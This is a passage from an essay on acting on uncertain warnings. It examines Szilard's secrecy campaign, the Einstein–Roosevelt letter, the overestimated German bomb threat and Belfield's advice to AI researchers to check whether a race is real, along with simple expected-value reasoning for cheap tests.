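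Critics of secrecy had warned that it would stop physicists from correcting one another's errors. This hurt the Germans, but it hurt the Allies too. French physicists who had escaped to England were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them and thought carbon an unlikely choice. Secrecy also gave the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov a clue about the Allied bomb project. In 1942 he noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this meant the two countries were working on a bomb.

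### A letter that might have been a false alarm

Szilard's second precaution was to alert governments. In July 1939 he and Wigner worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and they went to Einstein because he knew the Queen of the Belgians. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, advised them to write to President Roosevelt instead. Szilard drafted a letter, and Einstein signed it. Szilard later said that most scientists greatly feared making fools of themselves, but that Einstein was willing to sound the alarm even though it might well prove false.

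Under the threshold rule, sending the letter was an easy decision. It asked Roosevelt mainly to keep in touch with the physicists and help them find money. At worst it would have caused some embarrassment, so even a sceptic who put the chance of a bomb at one per cent could have signed it.

The warning had little immediate effect. Sachs saw Roosevelt in October, and the President appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting Colonel Adamson, the Army's representative, said that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that the morale of the troops won wars anyway. Wigner replied politely that if so, perhaps somebody should cut the Army's budget. Adamson then told them they could have their $2,000. According to *The Intellectual Migration*, nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a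 chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Grace that the letter hardly affected when the United States built the bomb. He thought a similar committee would have appeared without it. He saw the turning point as the British MAUD report of 1941, which persuaded Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's head of wartime research, that a bomb was practical. Briggs had received the report and filed it away. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why nobody had answered and took the British results directly to American scientists. Ord calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb project in its last three years as in its first three.

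### The race with Germany

The scientists who wanted an American bomb did so mainly because they expected Germany to build one. The discoverers of fission worked in Berlin, under a government bent on conquest. But a country's ability to start a project is weak evidence that it will finish it. The historian Mark Walker describes the German and American efforts as comparable until the summer of 1942. By then the German Army had decided that the research could not influence the outcome of the war and had handed it to a civilian agency. Werner Heisenberg kept the research funded partly by arguing that the Americans were probably doing the same work.

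Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, go further and say a German bomb programme never started. They think a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means. A few plutonium bombs might just have been possible by 1944 if an all-out project had begun by about mid-1940, but none of the German physicists had worked out how a bomb would function. Walker thinks these scientists did try, with the resources they had. Nobody in this dispute claims that Germany made the enormous industrial effort a bomb required.

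Szilard was therefore right about the physics but wrong about Germany. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, notes from February 1944, he assumed that the United States had lost its early lead over other countries. He could test the physics himself, but what Germany would do depended on army officials, the course of the war and the demands of other weapons, none of which he could observe.

The Allies did have some evidence about whether Germany was building a bomb. German physicists, including those any bomb project would have needed, published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. In Britain, Rudolf Peierls read the German journals during the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never studied the German papers systematically. Such evidence could mislead, and in March 1944 Oppenheimer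 warned that one revealing German paper might be a deliberate deception. But reading the journals took very little effort, and the answer affected a two-billion-dollar decision.

In a 2015 study for MIRI, Katja Grace examined whether Szilard's efforts reduced the danger, and warned that nobody had separately vetted the conclusions. Grace's account is fairly favorable to Szilard's judgment but suggests that his influence was limited. Grace found that the secret patent of 1934 did not keep the idea from anyone or interest the military in it. The secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project on average, but this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The committee that followed Einstein's letter did not appear to have caused the later acceleration in America.

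Fear of Germany had a much larger effect than Szilard's letter did. Walker argues in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) that without the threat of a German bomb, there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards. Frisch and Peierls had also urged the British to hurry because Germany might already be developing the weapon. The precaution against a German bomb helped to create another nuclear danger, as Sunstein's objection would lead one to expect.

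Haydn Belfield takes this as a warning in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American national income, and Belfield thinks the scientists' campaign may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. The United States also overestimated its rival's missiles. In 1958 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles within about three years. By 1961 it had found four, while the United States had about forty. Belfield advises people to make sure a race is real before joining it, and to be wary when secrecy keeps them from checking. The essay is mainly for AI researchers, who may one day believe they have to outrun a dangerous competitor.

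Readers raised two good objections. One thought Belfield was judging with hindsight, since a physicist in 1941 had to consider that Hitler might get the only atomic bomb. Belfield agreed that joining the project had arguably been right at the time. Another pointed out that countries also underestimate rivals, as the Americans did when they expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build a bomb and it took four years. Belfield admitted that the essay didn't show which mistake is more common. A July article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) made a more cautious case, which accepted that some sprints are justified and called for better intelligence about what other countries can and intend to do.

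The case for building the bomb also changed while the work went on. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb project, and he left Los Alamos because his reason for being there was gone. Belfield reports that he was the only scientist to resign. For anyone who supported the work because of Germany, p had fallen almost to zero, but by then the project was well funded and had momentum, and the war with Japan continued.

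### Cheaper responses

A warning too weak to justify an expensive precaution may still justify finding out more. Suppose a precaution costs 100 and would halve a loss of 1,000. It is worth taking if the danger has more than a 20 per cent chance of being real, but not at ten per cent. Now suppose a test costing 2 would reveal whether the danger is real. At ten per cent, the test would usually show that the precaution is unnecessary. One time in ten, it would lead people to spend 100 to prevent a loss of 500, a gain of 400. The test is therefore worth 40 on average, and it would cover its cost even if the danger had only a one in 200 chance of being real. This assumes that the test is reliable and that there is time to act on the result.

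A calculation is often the easiest way to test such a warning. Frisch and Peierls apparently took a few days to work out how a uranium-235 bomb would function. No one in Germany did so during the war, and according to Ord the American programme failed to consider fast neutrons for two years, until the British explained them. A government that paid two or three good theorists to settle the question in 1939 would have learned more than it did from Briggs's committee. But calculations about weapons can be dangerous, because readers could learn how to make the bomb from the same calculation that could have ended the worry.

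Experiments are more useful if they can refute the warning as well as support it. If Szilard and Zinn had seen no neutrons in March 1939, the fear of a uranium bomb would have largely gone away. Measuring the absorption of graphite was the obvious next step, but it was delayed about nine months for lack of $6,000. In July 1939 Szilard urged Fermi to skip detailed measurements of each quantity and collect enough graphite and uranium to approach a working reactor. Fermi responded coolly, and the threshold rule gives him some support on this point, since a small measurement could show whether the large purchase was worth making.

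People can also agree in advance on what they will do if certain evidence appears. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 90 per cent may both accept such a plan, because each expects the evidence to prove them right. Szilard proposed a plan like this in his letter to Joliot, asking for secrecy only if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. But Joliot had not agreed to it when the neutrons appeared, and by then he had a discovery to lose. Such plans work best when people commit themselves before they know whom the evidence will hurt, and when the evidence will come early enough to leave time to act.

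A plan also needs a condition for stopping. The physicists who joined the Manhattan Project to forestall Hitler never agreed on what news from Germany would end their part in it. When they learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, only Rotblat left, and he was threatened with deportation if he told his colleagues why.
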